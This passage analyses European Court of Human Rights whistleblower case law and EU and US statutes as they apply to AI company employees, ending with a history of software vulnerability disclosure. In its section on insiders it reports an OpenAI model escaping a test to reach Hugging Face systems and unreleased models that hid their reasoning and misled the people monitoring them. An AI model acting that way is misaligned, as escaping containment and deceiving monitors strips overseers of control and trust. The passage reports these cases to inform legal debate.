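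Good faith is mainly about motive. It is not enough by itself, since Gawlik acted in good faith and still lost. The Court asks whether the leaker wanted money or some other advantage, or was pursuing a grievance. An employee who sells information can therefore expect weaker protection even if the information is true. The Court also considers whom the leaker approached, and it counted in Heinisch's favor that she had not gone straight to the media or handed out flyers. An applicant in a Portuguese case who relied on rumor failed the test.

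The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression argued in 2015 that people who believe their information to be true deserve protection whatever their motives, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive also protects them regardless of motive. A good argument for this is that the public benefits just as much from a true warning when the person giving it dislikes her boss. The Court has nevertheless kept motive as a criterion.

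### How strong the public interest is

The Court has long taken a broad view of what the public may want to know. In Halet, it added a scale: the public interest in a leak is strongest if the information reveals unlawful acts, weaker if the acts are lawful but reprehensible, and weakest if the information only adds to a controversy over whether anything harmful is happening.

In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the public interest in disclosure was strong. Constantin Bucur worked in a Romanian Intelligence Service unit that monitored telephone calls, and he came to believe that the service was illegally tapping journalists and politicians. His superior rebuked him when he raised it. In 1996 he released recordings at a press conference, and a military court later gave him a two-year suspended prison sentence. The Strasbourg judges found a violation and stressed how much the issue mattered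 in a country that had lived under close surveillance by the secret services.

Heinisch's case belongs in the middle. Understaffing a nursing home may break no law, but the European Court of Human Rights called information about poor care for vulnerable people vitally important. The classes are therefore a guide to how much weight information should get, and serious but lawful misconduct could well matter more than a trivial offense.

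The scale affects how much harm a leak may do before the leaker loses protection. Suppose three employees of a water company each leak a document, and the leaks do equal damage. The first document shows that the company forged its test results. The second shows that it met a weak legal standard while knowing that the water made some people ill. The third shows how officials and the company negotiated a standard on which experts disagree. The first employee has the strongest claim and the third has the weakest. The third could lose even though her document is genuine and newspapers are eager to print it.

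It is unclear what the weakest class covers. The Court describes it as information about the functioning of public authorities, but later adds that the conduct of companies can also be of public interest. This uncertainty matters for anyone who leaks information about a danger that is nobody's fault, as an AI company's employee might.

Judges must also consider why the information was secret. Laws on medical confidentiality or military secrets usually exist to protect someone. The more important that protection is, the stronger the public interest in disclosure has to be, especially if the documents concern people other than the employer.

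### Counting all the harm

In Guja and Bucur, the employer was a public body, so damaging it could also harm the public by reducing trust in the prosecutors or the intelligence service. In Heinisch and Gawlik, the Court also counted harm to business interests and reputations, including the reputation of the doctor Gawlik had accused.

Halet thought it dangerous to weigh the public interest against a private company's commercial reputation, and he asked the European Court of Human Rights to drop that criterion. The Court kept it and made it broader. Courts must now weigh "the detrimental effects, taken as a whole", including harm to clients and other third parties, property, professional secrecy and the wider economy.

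This gives courts more to weigh against the leaker, but it also makes it harder for employers to rely on vague claims of harm. The Luxembourg court had written in general terms about PwC's damaged image and lost trust, and the Strasbourg judges faulted it for not explaining how large the damage was or why it outweighed the public interest.

The wider wording also lets judges consider information hazards. If strangers learned from a leaked document how to do something dangerous, the injuries they caused would be among the leak's detrimental effects, and states may restrict speech to protect public safety. In the cases described here, the harms were only to reputations, trust and secrecy, so nobody knows how the Court would weigh a small chance of a great many deaths.

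It is also unclear whether judges should assess the harm that was likely at the time of disclosure or the harm that actually followed. The Court refers in one place to effects that a disclosure is "likely to entail" and elsewhere to effects "arising from" it. A leaker who recklessly published something dangerous, but by luck hurt nobody, would do much better under the second wording.

### The severity of the punishment

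The Court worries that dismissal without notice, the heaviest penalty in employment law, may deter colleagues who would otherwise speak up, and it has the same concern about criminal penalties. A conviction can matter more than the size of the fine. Judges also consider the combined effect of everything done to the person, such as a dismissal followed by a prosecution.

Even so, a harsh penalty does not decide a case. Gawlik's employer dismissed him without notice, and the European Court of Human Rights still ruled against him. The Court also accepts that states may legitimately treat a leak as a crime, depending on what the person disclosed and which duty of secrecy they broke.

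### Halet v. Luxembourg

An auditor named Antoine Deltour leaked documents from PwC before Halet did. In October 2010, the day before he left the firm, Deltour copied about 45,000 pages, including hundreds of agreements in which Luxembourg's tax office approved favorable arrangements for multinational companies in advance. He gave them to a journalist, and a French television program reported on them in May 2012. Halet saw the program and offered the journalist more. Between October and December that year, he handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters. The journalist used some of them in a second program in 2013, and a consortium of journalists put all 16 documents online in November 2014, in the affair known as Luxleaks.

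PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg court convicted him of theft, breach of professional secrecy and other offenses. It gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. In 2017 the appeal court removed the prison sentence and kept the fine. Applying the Guja criteria, it accepted that he had acted in good faith, that the documents were authentic, that corporate taxation was a matter of public interest and that he had no realistic alternative to the media. But it held that his documents had contributed nothing "essential, new and previously unknown", because Deltour's leak had already exposed the tax agreements. It therefore found that the harm to PwC outweighed the value of the leak. Deltour eventually won an acquittal for the tax documents he had given the journalist.

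A Chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled against Halet in May 2021, by five votes to two. It thought the three adjectives might be too narrow in other circumstances, but that here they were only part of a careful balancing of interests. It also considered the fine too mild to deter him or anyone else from speaking.

Halet then took the case to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, which found a violation on February 14, 2023, by 12 votes to five. The majority rejected the idea that a leak must contain something new. The judges reasoned that public debates go on for years and that people may have to raise an alarm several times before the authorities act. The tax returns also informed the public in a way the agreements did not, because few people can follow the legal structures behind a multinational's tax planning, but any taxpayer can understand a tax return, especially that of a company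 she has heard of. The Luxembourg court had held Halet's choice of famous companies against him, but the majority thought it made his leak more informative.

The majority then weighed the interests itself. It counted the harm to PwC's reputation and to its clients, the theft of the data and the breach of professional secrecy against Halet. It noted that PwC had one difficult year, but that its turnover and workforce then grew. It concluded that the public interest outweighed all of this and that any criminal conviction, however small the fine, was disproportionate. Luxembourg had to pay Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

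Halet also argued that if his documents added little to the debate Deltour had started, they could not have added so much to the damage to PwC's reputation. This argument fits the counterfactual baseline well. A court that discounts the benefit of a repeated leak should also discount the harm, but the Luxembourg judges discounted only the benefit. The Grand Chamber did not address the argument directly and reached its result by giving the benefit more weight.

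Four of the five dissenters, in a joint opinion, accepted most of the refinements but objected to protecting leaks that merely spark a debate. They wrote that almost anything could qualify, even the health of a political leader or the contents of a politician's bank account, which the law keeps confidential for good reason. They would let a journalist publish such information while still punishing the doctor or bank clerk who leaked it. The four also considered the new class unnecessary because Halet had exposed conduct that was at least reprehensible.

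They also thought the majority had been unfair to Luxembourg. Its courts had faithfully applied the criteria as they stood in 2017, acquitted the journalist and eventually largely cleared Deltour, but the Strasbourg court then changed the criteria and found a violation under the new ones. They were also surprised that the majority had counted harm to clients, theft and the breach of professional secrecy as additional harms and still found that the benefit outweighed the harm.

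That last objection is hard to answer. The majority explained at length why tax returns matter to the public, but it compared the harms in one paragraph and never said how much weight it gave each. A lawyer advising the next leaker can learn from the judgment which factors a court will consider, but much less about how it will decide.

### Information that is already public

Halet leaked secret documents about a subject that was already public, but in two older cases the information itself had already come out. *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991) arose from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5. English courts had barred two newspapers from printing his allegations, and they kept the ban in force after the book appeared in the United States in July 1987. The Strasbourg judges accepted the ban by a narrow majority for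 the period before American publication. They unanimously rejected it for the period afterwards, because anyone could by then get the book and the secrecy it was meant to protect no longer existed.

In *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995), a Dutch weekly obtained an internal report of the country's security service and printed it. The authorities seized the issue, but the staff reprinted it overnight and sold about 2,500 copies on the streets of Amsterdam the next day. The Dutch courts later ordered the issue withdrawn from circulation. The European Court found a violation because a large number of people could already have read the report.

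A state therefore loses much of its reason for suppressing information once the information is widely available. Availability is a matter of degree, but 2,500 copies of a magazine were enough. These cases involved embarrassing or politically sensitive material, which does most of its damage when people first learn of it. A dangerous method can remain an attention hazard after it is public, and neither judgment settles whether a state could punish someone for spreading it further.

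### When the state must warn people

The Court has also ruled on a state's failure to inform people about a danger. In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), the applicants lived about a kilometer from a chemical factory where an accident in 1976 had put 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. They wanted the authorities to tell them what risks they faced and what to do in an accident. The Court held that Italy had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life, because the residents were still waiting for essential information when the factory stopped making fertilizer in 1994. It did not find a duty to inform them under Article 10, which stops a state from blocking information that others are willing to share but does not generally oblige it to collect and publish information of its own.

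*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) applied similar reasoning to the right to life, under Article 2. In 1991 experts warned the authorities in Istanbul that methane could explode at a rubbish dump beside a slum. It exploded in 1993, killing 39 people, including nine relatives of the man who brought the case. The authorities' failings included not giving residents the information they needed to judge the risk. The Court added that a warning alone would not have been enough, because the authorities also had to take practical steps to protect people.

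Thomas Roche, a former British soldier, took part in mustard gas and nerve gas tests at the Porton Down research center in the 1960s. When he later fell ill, he spent years trying to get the records. In *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the Court again relied on Article 8. It held that the state should have provided an effective and accessible procedure for finding out what risks he had run, and that releasing documents piece by piece in response to his claims did not meet that obligation.

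These judgments put the duty on the state, and none of them gives an employee permission to leak. They do help her argue that the public interest is strong, because a government cannot easily call information unimportant if it should have published that information itself. All three cases concerned particular people exposed to a known physical danger. Extending the duty to telling the whole population about a weakness in encryption or in an AI model's safeguards would be a considerable step. Such a warning might also help attackers, whereas warning people about a rubbish dump does not make it more likely to explode.

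### Limits of the test

The Court rules only after a punishment has happened, so nobody planning a leak can ask it in advance whether she would be protected. Guja waited almost five years after his dismissal for a final judgment, and Halet waited more than ten after he handed over the documents. Winning may not restore a career. Moldova reinstated Guja in 2008 but dismissed him again within weeks, and in 2018 the Court found that the second dismissal had also violated Article 10.

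The Court also decides each case on its facts. Halet asked it to define a whistleblower, and it declined, as it always has. This lets judges respond to situations that nobody foresaw, but it makes the law hard to use for someone who has to act quickly. An employee can improve her position by checking her facts, trying internal channels that might work and disclosing no more than she needs to, but she cannot know how a court will weigh the public interest against the harm. The Convention does not protect her in countries outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States.

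The European Court of Human Rights also limits its special protection for whistleblowers to people in a working relationship, because workers owe their employer loyalty and discretion and depend on that employer for their living. The Court looks at the actual working relationship rather than its legal label, so a contractor may qualify. In a Polish case, it held that a civil servant was not a whistleblower because he had no privileged access to the information, did not appear to owe secrecy about it and had suffered no consequences at work.

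An independent researcher who tests a product from home owes its maker no duty of loyalty, so the Court would not ask whether she had tried internal channels first. If a state punished her for publishing, Article 10 would still apply, but judges would use the general necessity test instead of the Guja criteria.

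## Employees of AI companies who want to warn the public

The Strasbourg court developed the Guja criteria in cases about matters such as political pressure on prosecutors, poor care in a nursing home and corporate tax returns. An employee of an AI company may instead want to reveal a measurement suggesting that her employer's product could help strangers cause mass harm. An invented case shows how the six criteria might apply to her.

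### An invented test result

Suppose an employee tests models for an AI company in an EU country. The company has run a trial of an unreleased model with 60 people who have no training in biology. They all attempted a task that stands in for work on a dangerous pathogen, half using the model and half using only the internet. Twelve of the 30 with the model succeeded, compared with four of the 30 without it. The testers had switched off the safeguards to see what the model could do.

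The internal report calls the uplift serious. Management plans to release the model in three weeks without disclosing the trial. The release will include filters on biology questions, which management considers adequate. She raises her objections with her manager and then with the head of safety. Both already know the result and tell her the decision stands.

The employee could give a journalist a single page with the size of the trial, the result, the fact that the safeguards were off and the company's plans. Or she could hand over the whole file, including the tasks, the model's answers and transcripts of what the successful participants typed.

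### Leaking only the conclusion

With the single page, she would have a good chance of winning in Strasbourg. She tried the internal channels and was clearly refused. A court would still ask why she did not go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Her best answer is that three weeks is very little time for a regulator to act. That answer would be stronger if she had also reported to the AI Office and heard nothing.

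The figures are genuine, but she has to describe them fairly. If she said that the model on sale next month would triple an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon, she would be wrong, because the trial measured one task with the safeguards off. Gawlik, the doctor in Liechtenstein, lost his case because he had not read the paper files. To avoid a similar mistake, she would need to read how the testers ran the trial and ask how well the filters performed.

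Nothing suggests that the employee is acting in bad faith, though a court might reconsider if she were about to join a competitor. The public interest in disclosure is strong because lives may be at stake and outsiders can rarely discover such findings themselves. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who argues that the tests companies publish may not reflect how they use their models.

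Against this, disclosure would hurt the company's reputation and might delay a launch. It would also create some attention hazard, since a would-be attacker learns that this model is worth trying. But the page contains no method, and the attacker would still have to get past the filters. If the company dismissed the employee without notice and prosecutors charged her with revealing trade secrets, a court would probably find the punishment disproportionate.

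### Leaking the full test materials

If she gave the journalist the whole file, she would probably lose, even with the same motives and history of complaints. The biggest difference would be under the damage criterion. The transcripts show which questions led to success, and someone could put those questions to another model with weaker safeguards. Even if the newspaper printed none of the file, a hacker could steal it. The file also contains the participants' personal data and much more of the company's confidential work.

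Publishing the file would add little to the public interest, because readers can judge the company's conduct from the single page. The file would usefully let biologists check the result, but she could achieve that by sending it to a regulator. That option also weakens her argument about channels, because the short deadline explains why she had to warn the public quickly, but not why a newspaper needed the transcripts.

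The full file would better prove that the employee's disclosure is authentic, since a company can deny a one-page summary more easily than 200 pages of its own records. That is a reason to show the journalist some proof, such as the report's title page and summary, but not the rest. If the employee disclosed the whole file, a dismissal that would have looked excessive for the single page could look reasonable.

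Other facts could reverse either result. She might lose over the single page if the company had already reported the trial to the AI Office, or if she had not disclosed that the safeguards were off. She might win over the file if she had first removed the tasks, answers and transcripts and kept the methods and scores. It is probably safest to send the evidence to the AI Office and, if the office does not act in time, to give the press only the conclusion.

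### Where AI strains the test

It is often unclear whether an AI company that releases a risky model has broken any law. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but a company that has run a trial and built filters can argue that it has complied. If a court agreed, the employee's leak would fall into one of the lower classes from the Halet judgment. She would have to show that the company's silence was reprehensible or rely on the weakest class, which covers information that only adds to a debate. It seems odd to put a possible threat to thousands of lives in the same class as a dispute over tax policy, and a sensible court would give more weight to the size of the danger than to the class.

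The evidence is also a matter of probability, whereas the letters Guja leaked were either genuine or forged, and Gawlik's patients had either needed morphine or not. In the invented trial, the best estimate is that the model tripled the success rate. If the model made no difference, a gap this large in its favor would appear about 2% of the time. With 60 participants, the data fit anything from a 10% improvement to an eightfold one. The employee cannot repeat the experiment, and even a perfect trial would not show whether anyone will attempt an attack. It would be fairer for a court to ask whether she reported the result and its uncertainty accurately than whether the model is dangerous.

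In the older cases, the public mostly stood to gain from a leak, and the employer or its clients stood to lose. When a leak contains a dangerous method, members of the public are also the likely victims. A judge then has to compare the lives a warning might save with the deaths the details might cause, as a finder must before publishing. Weighing the public's right to know against a company's reputation is no longer enough. The Court's concern about deterring other employees is also less persuasive here, because society may want to deter people from leaking working instructions.

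Finally, few outside bodies can both evaluate hazardous findings and store them securely. A labor inspector or local prosecutor could spot a forged safety certificate but could not judge an uplift trial, and might keep the transcripts on an ordinary office computer. An employee with a hazardous file therefore has fewer suitable recipients than the law allows. If the only competent body is slow to respond, she has no equally safe alternative.

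### What the statutes protect

An employee usually wants to know her legal position before she speaks, so statutes are more useful to her than a European Court of Human Rights judgment that comes years later. The table compares the main statutes as they apply to AI companies.

| Law or channel | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Does it protect telling the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
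| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies | Yes, on conditions |
| EU AI Office's tool | People with a professional connection to certain AI providers | Breaches of the AI Act and other harmful practices | The AI Office | No |
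| California's SB 53 | Safety staff for catastrophic risks; all employees for violations | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | No |
| New York's general labor law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | No |
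| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees; contractors too in the 2026 version | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers | Managers, federal authorities, Congress | No |

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Under its chapter on *Public Disclosures*, a person may go to the press if she has reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six for an authority in justified cases. She may also go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or have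 little prospect of success.

These conditions don't fit the invented case well. If the employee waited three months for the AI Office, the model would already have been on sale for about ten weeks. To go public sooner, she would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger. That exception would be easier to invoke if the company planned to release the model's weights, which nobody can recall, than if it kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it in an afternoon.

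Under the Directive, the employee must also point to a breach of EU rules. This includes conduct that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, but not a danger that no EU rule covers. Article 10 covers lawful conduct too, but its test is stricter than the Directive's in some respects, such as good faith, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. An employee might therefore be protected under one but not the other.

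Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave August 2, 2026, as the date when the Directive would start protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened its reporting channel about eight months before that date. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can write in any EU language, attach documents, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists contractors, shareholders and board members among those who can use it. A hobbyist with no connection to the company has to use a separate complaints form, which requires a name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

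The channel accepts a wider range of reports than the law protects. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, quotes an invitation to report any activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they violate the AI Act. But the Directive may not protect someone who reports a lawful danger if her employer identifies her. Before August 2026, she was at risk even when she reported a clear breach of the AI Act, unless the same conduct also broke another EU law that the Directive covered.

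According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the California law, which took effect in January 2026, protects all employees who report violations of the law. It protects those who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule only if they are "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity tester probably qualifies, but a salesperson who happens to see the tester's report probably does not. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes this definition as too narrow. SB 53 also governs only employment contracts under California law, so the tester in the invented case could not use it even if her employer were headquartered in San Francisco.

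The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One of the listed ways a model could do this is by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. An employee whose evidence is a trial of 60 novices would have to argue that success at one task amounts to expert-level help, and that the internet does not already offer the same help.

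The California Legislature's *SB 53* does more for reporting inside the company. It requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must update the person who reported every month and give its directors and officers a summary every quarter. In the invented case, the quarterly summary would at least have put the objection before the board, but with a release three weeks away, it could easily have come too late.

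New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models signed in December 2025, appears to have no whistleblower clause. However, the state's general labor law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when no law has been broken. The public bodies that may receive these reports include elected local councils. In October 2026, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited current and former employees of AI companies to come forward, "either on the record or confidentially", as Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. An employee in New York could accept the invitation with some legal protection, but California's SB 53 does not list city councils among the recipients of reports.

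No federal law yet fills these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had passed neither by August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argued for the proposal in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They consider its "substantial and specific" danger standard much better than California's threshold. That standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe.

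Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. The proposed act probably would have, but it would not have protected her for telling a newspaper.

Even an employee covered by a statute may struggle to show why she lost her job. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. The EU Directive and SB 53 both shift part of the burden of proof to the employer. Under the Directive, if an employee shows that she made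 a protected report and then suffered harm, the company must prove that it acted for other reasons.

### Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and classified information

An employee's confidentiality agreement restricts what she can tell some people more than others. Under the Whistleblower Directive, she cannot sign away her right to report, and she is not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she was reporting. She can disclose trade secrets on the same condition. The condition also limits how much she can disclose. For example, if she reported that a company had kept quiet about a trial, she would find it hard to argue that she needed to disclose participants' transcripts to do so.

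SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. The clause, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate. A confidentiality agreement still applies to disclosures to anyone else, including journalists and outside safety researchers. A federal trade secrets statute also gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. An employee whose company has done something dangerous but legal cannot safely rely on that immunity.

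AIWI suggests that some US insiders could qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, which bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. An employee would have to present a safety problem as something the company had misled investors about. That might work if the company had concealed a test result that could make a product fail, but her protection would depend on the harm to shareholders.

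Employees face the strictest limits on disclosing classified information. The Whistleblower Directive leaves national secrecy laws intact, SB 53 cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets, and an employee who gives classified material to a reporter can go to prison. This matters especially for tests of a model's biological and nuclear capabilities, because a company may run them with a government agency that contributes secret information. To report concerns that involve classified information, an employee would have to use the channels for people with security clearances, such as an inspector general. She would also have to be careful about stating her conclusion elsewhere, since even a one-sentence summary of a classified result can be classified.

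### What insiders have disclosed

Real insiders have mostly disclosed much less than the employee in the invented case. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although Sayidali and colleagues report that this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that whistleblower laws did not help, because the laws covered illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet illegal.

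"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. It accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets, and it disclosed no test results. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that its staff already had an anonymous hotline. California's SB 53 later gave some of OpenAI's safety staff part of what the letter had asked for, but no right to go public.

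Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working on the first and largest stage of training models. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. He said that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not make such decisions alone. He gave his own judgment but no internal documents or measurements.

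Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Stanciuc rightly treats the figure as a personal estimate. Still, Hubinger had confirmed the substance of a departing colleague's warning without revealing anything an attacker could use. Two days after Coxon resigned, LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cited a Semafor report that senators from both parties were working on a safety bill largely because of the resignation. A warning can evidently move politicians without new technical evidence, at least when the person giving it has left a valuable job.

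David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error and that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as its systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach, which was already public. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety and security, a statement of intent that is hard to test against Robinson's criticism of its culture.

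OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team shortly before the essay appeared. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said only that they had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies.

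The three published a letter on October 8 disputing this. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest model. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to audit the breach. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

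According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter also said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no specifics, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. If Korbak's account is accurate, an employee can lose her job over what she tells an evaluator her own company has hired, whereas OpenAI's account implies that the three broke rules any company handling hazardous findings would need. Either way, staff who do not know which conversation led to the dismissals have reason to avoid similar ones, including some their employer would want.

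On November 24, other insiders voiced their concerns anonymously through the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

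This is the closest real example of leaking only the conclusion, though it is less precise than the hypothetical single page. The sources described kinds of failure but gave no failure rates or test materials, so an attacker would learn almost nothing useful. However, readers could not tell whether a model had escaped control once in ten tests or once in ten thousand, or whether the sources were describing the same incidents. The number of sources makes it unlikely that one person with a grudge invented the story, but it cannot replace a figure that the company would have to confirm or dispute.

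In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that such models existed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back again even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither company published the test results the sources described.

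## How software security times the disclosure of flaws

There is no agreement on how long an AI company's employee should wait for her employer to act before warning the public. People who find software flaws have had rough answers to the same question since 2000, mostly between 45 and 90 days, which they reached after trying both secrecy and immediate publication.

### From secrecy to deadlines

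In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, disabled about 6,000 computers on the early internet. The Pentagon's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found a flaw could report it to CERT/CC, which told the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and generally published nothing until a fix existed. Many researchers came to resent this, because a vendor that faced no publicity could leave a flaw unfixed for months while intruders traded it.

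In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where subscribers posted full details of software flaws, often with working attack code. They argued that administrators could then protect themselves and that vendors could no longer deny the problem. Vendors replied that the list was arming criminals. In a 2001 essay, "It's Time to End Information Anarchy", Scott Culp of Microsoft blamed published attack code for several of that year's worms.

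By then a compromise was forming. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to reply before he felt free to publish. That October, CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Microsoft dropped "responsible disclosure" in 2010 in favor of "coordinated disclosure", partly because the older term implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible.

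Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline when it started in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A month later it added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors whose patches are nearly ready. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2021 it has held back technical details for 30 days after a timely patch, to give users time to install it.

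Of 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under the 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021, vendors fixed 93%. They took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline may have contributed to the faster fixes, but Google had no comparison group, and vendors were improving their update systems over the same years.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

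PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites, went through the whole disclosure process in 2026. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), it began on August 11, when the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, privately reported a flaw that let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day.

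A useful report explains what an attacker could do, which versions are affected and how to reproduce the problem. The vendor then has to confirm the problem. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. This takes much of the team's time. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Calif's report was easier to judge because the firm had a working attack to demonstrate.

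Writing the fix can be the slowest step. A PHP developer saw the first signs of this flaw in 2024, but every repair the team considered had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. Because the team decided by consensus and knew of no way to exploit the flaw, work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". After August 11 the fix became the top priority, and the team released it in 71 days. The team had no outside deadline in 2024, but its later speed was probably due at least as much to the proof that an attack worked, and to paid developers who could drop everything else, as to having a deadline.

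During the embargo, the agreed period in which a finding stays private, the vendor also prepares the people who will distribute the fix. PHP publishes source code, and most users get the software through other projects and companies. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the PHP team worked with those distributors, helped adapt the fix for versions it no longer supports, and gave firewall companies time to write rules that would protect sites whose owners were slow to update. Each step protects more users but adds people who could leak the finding.

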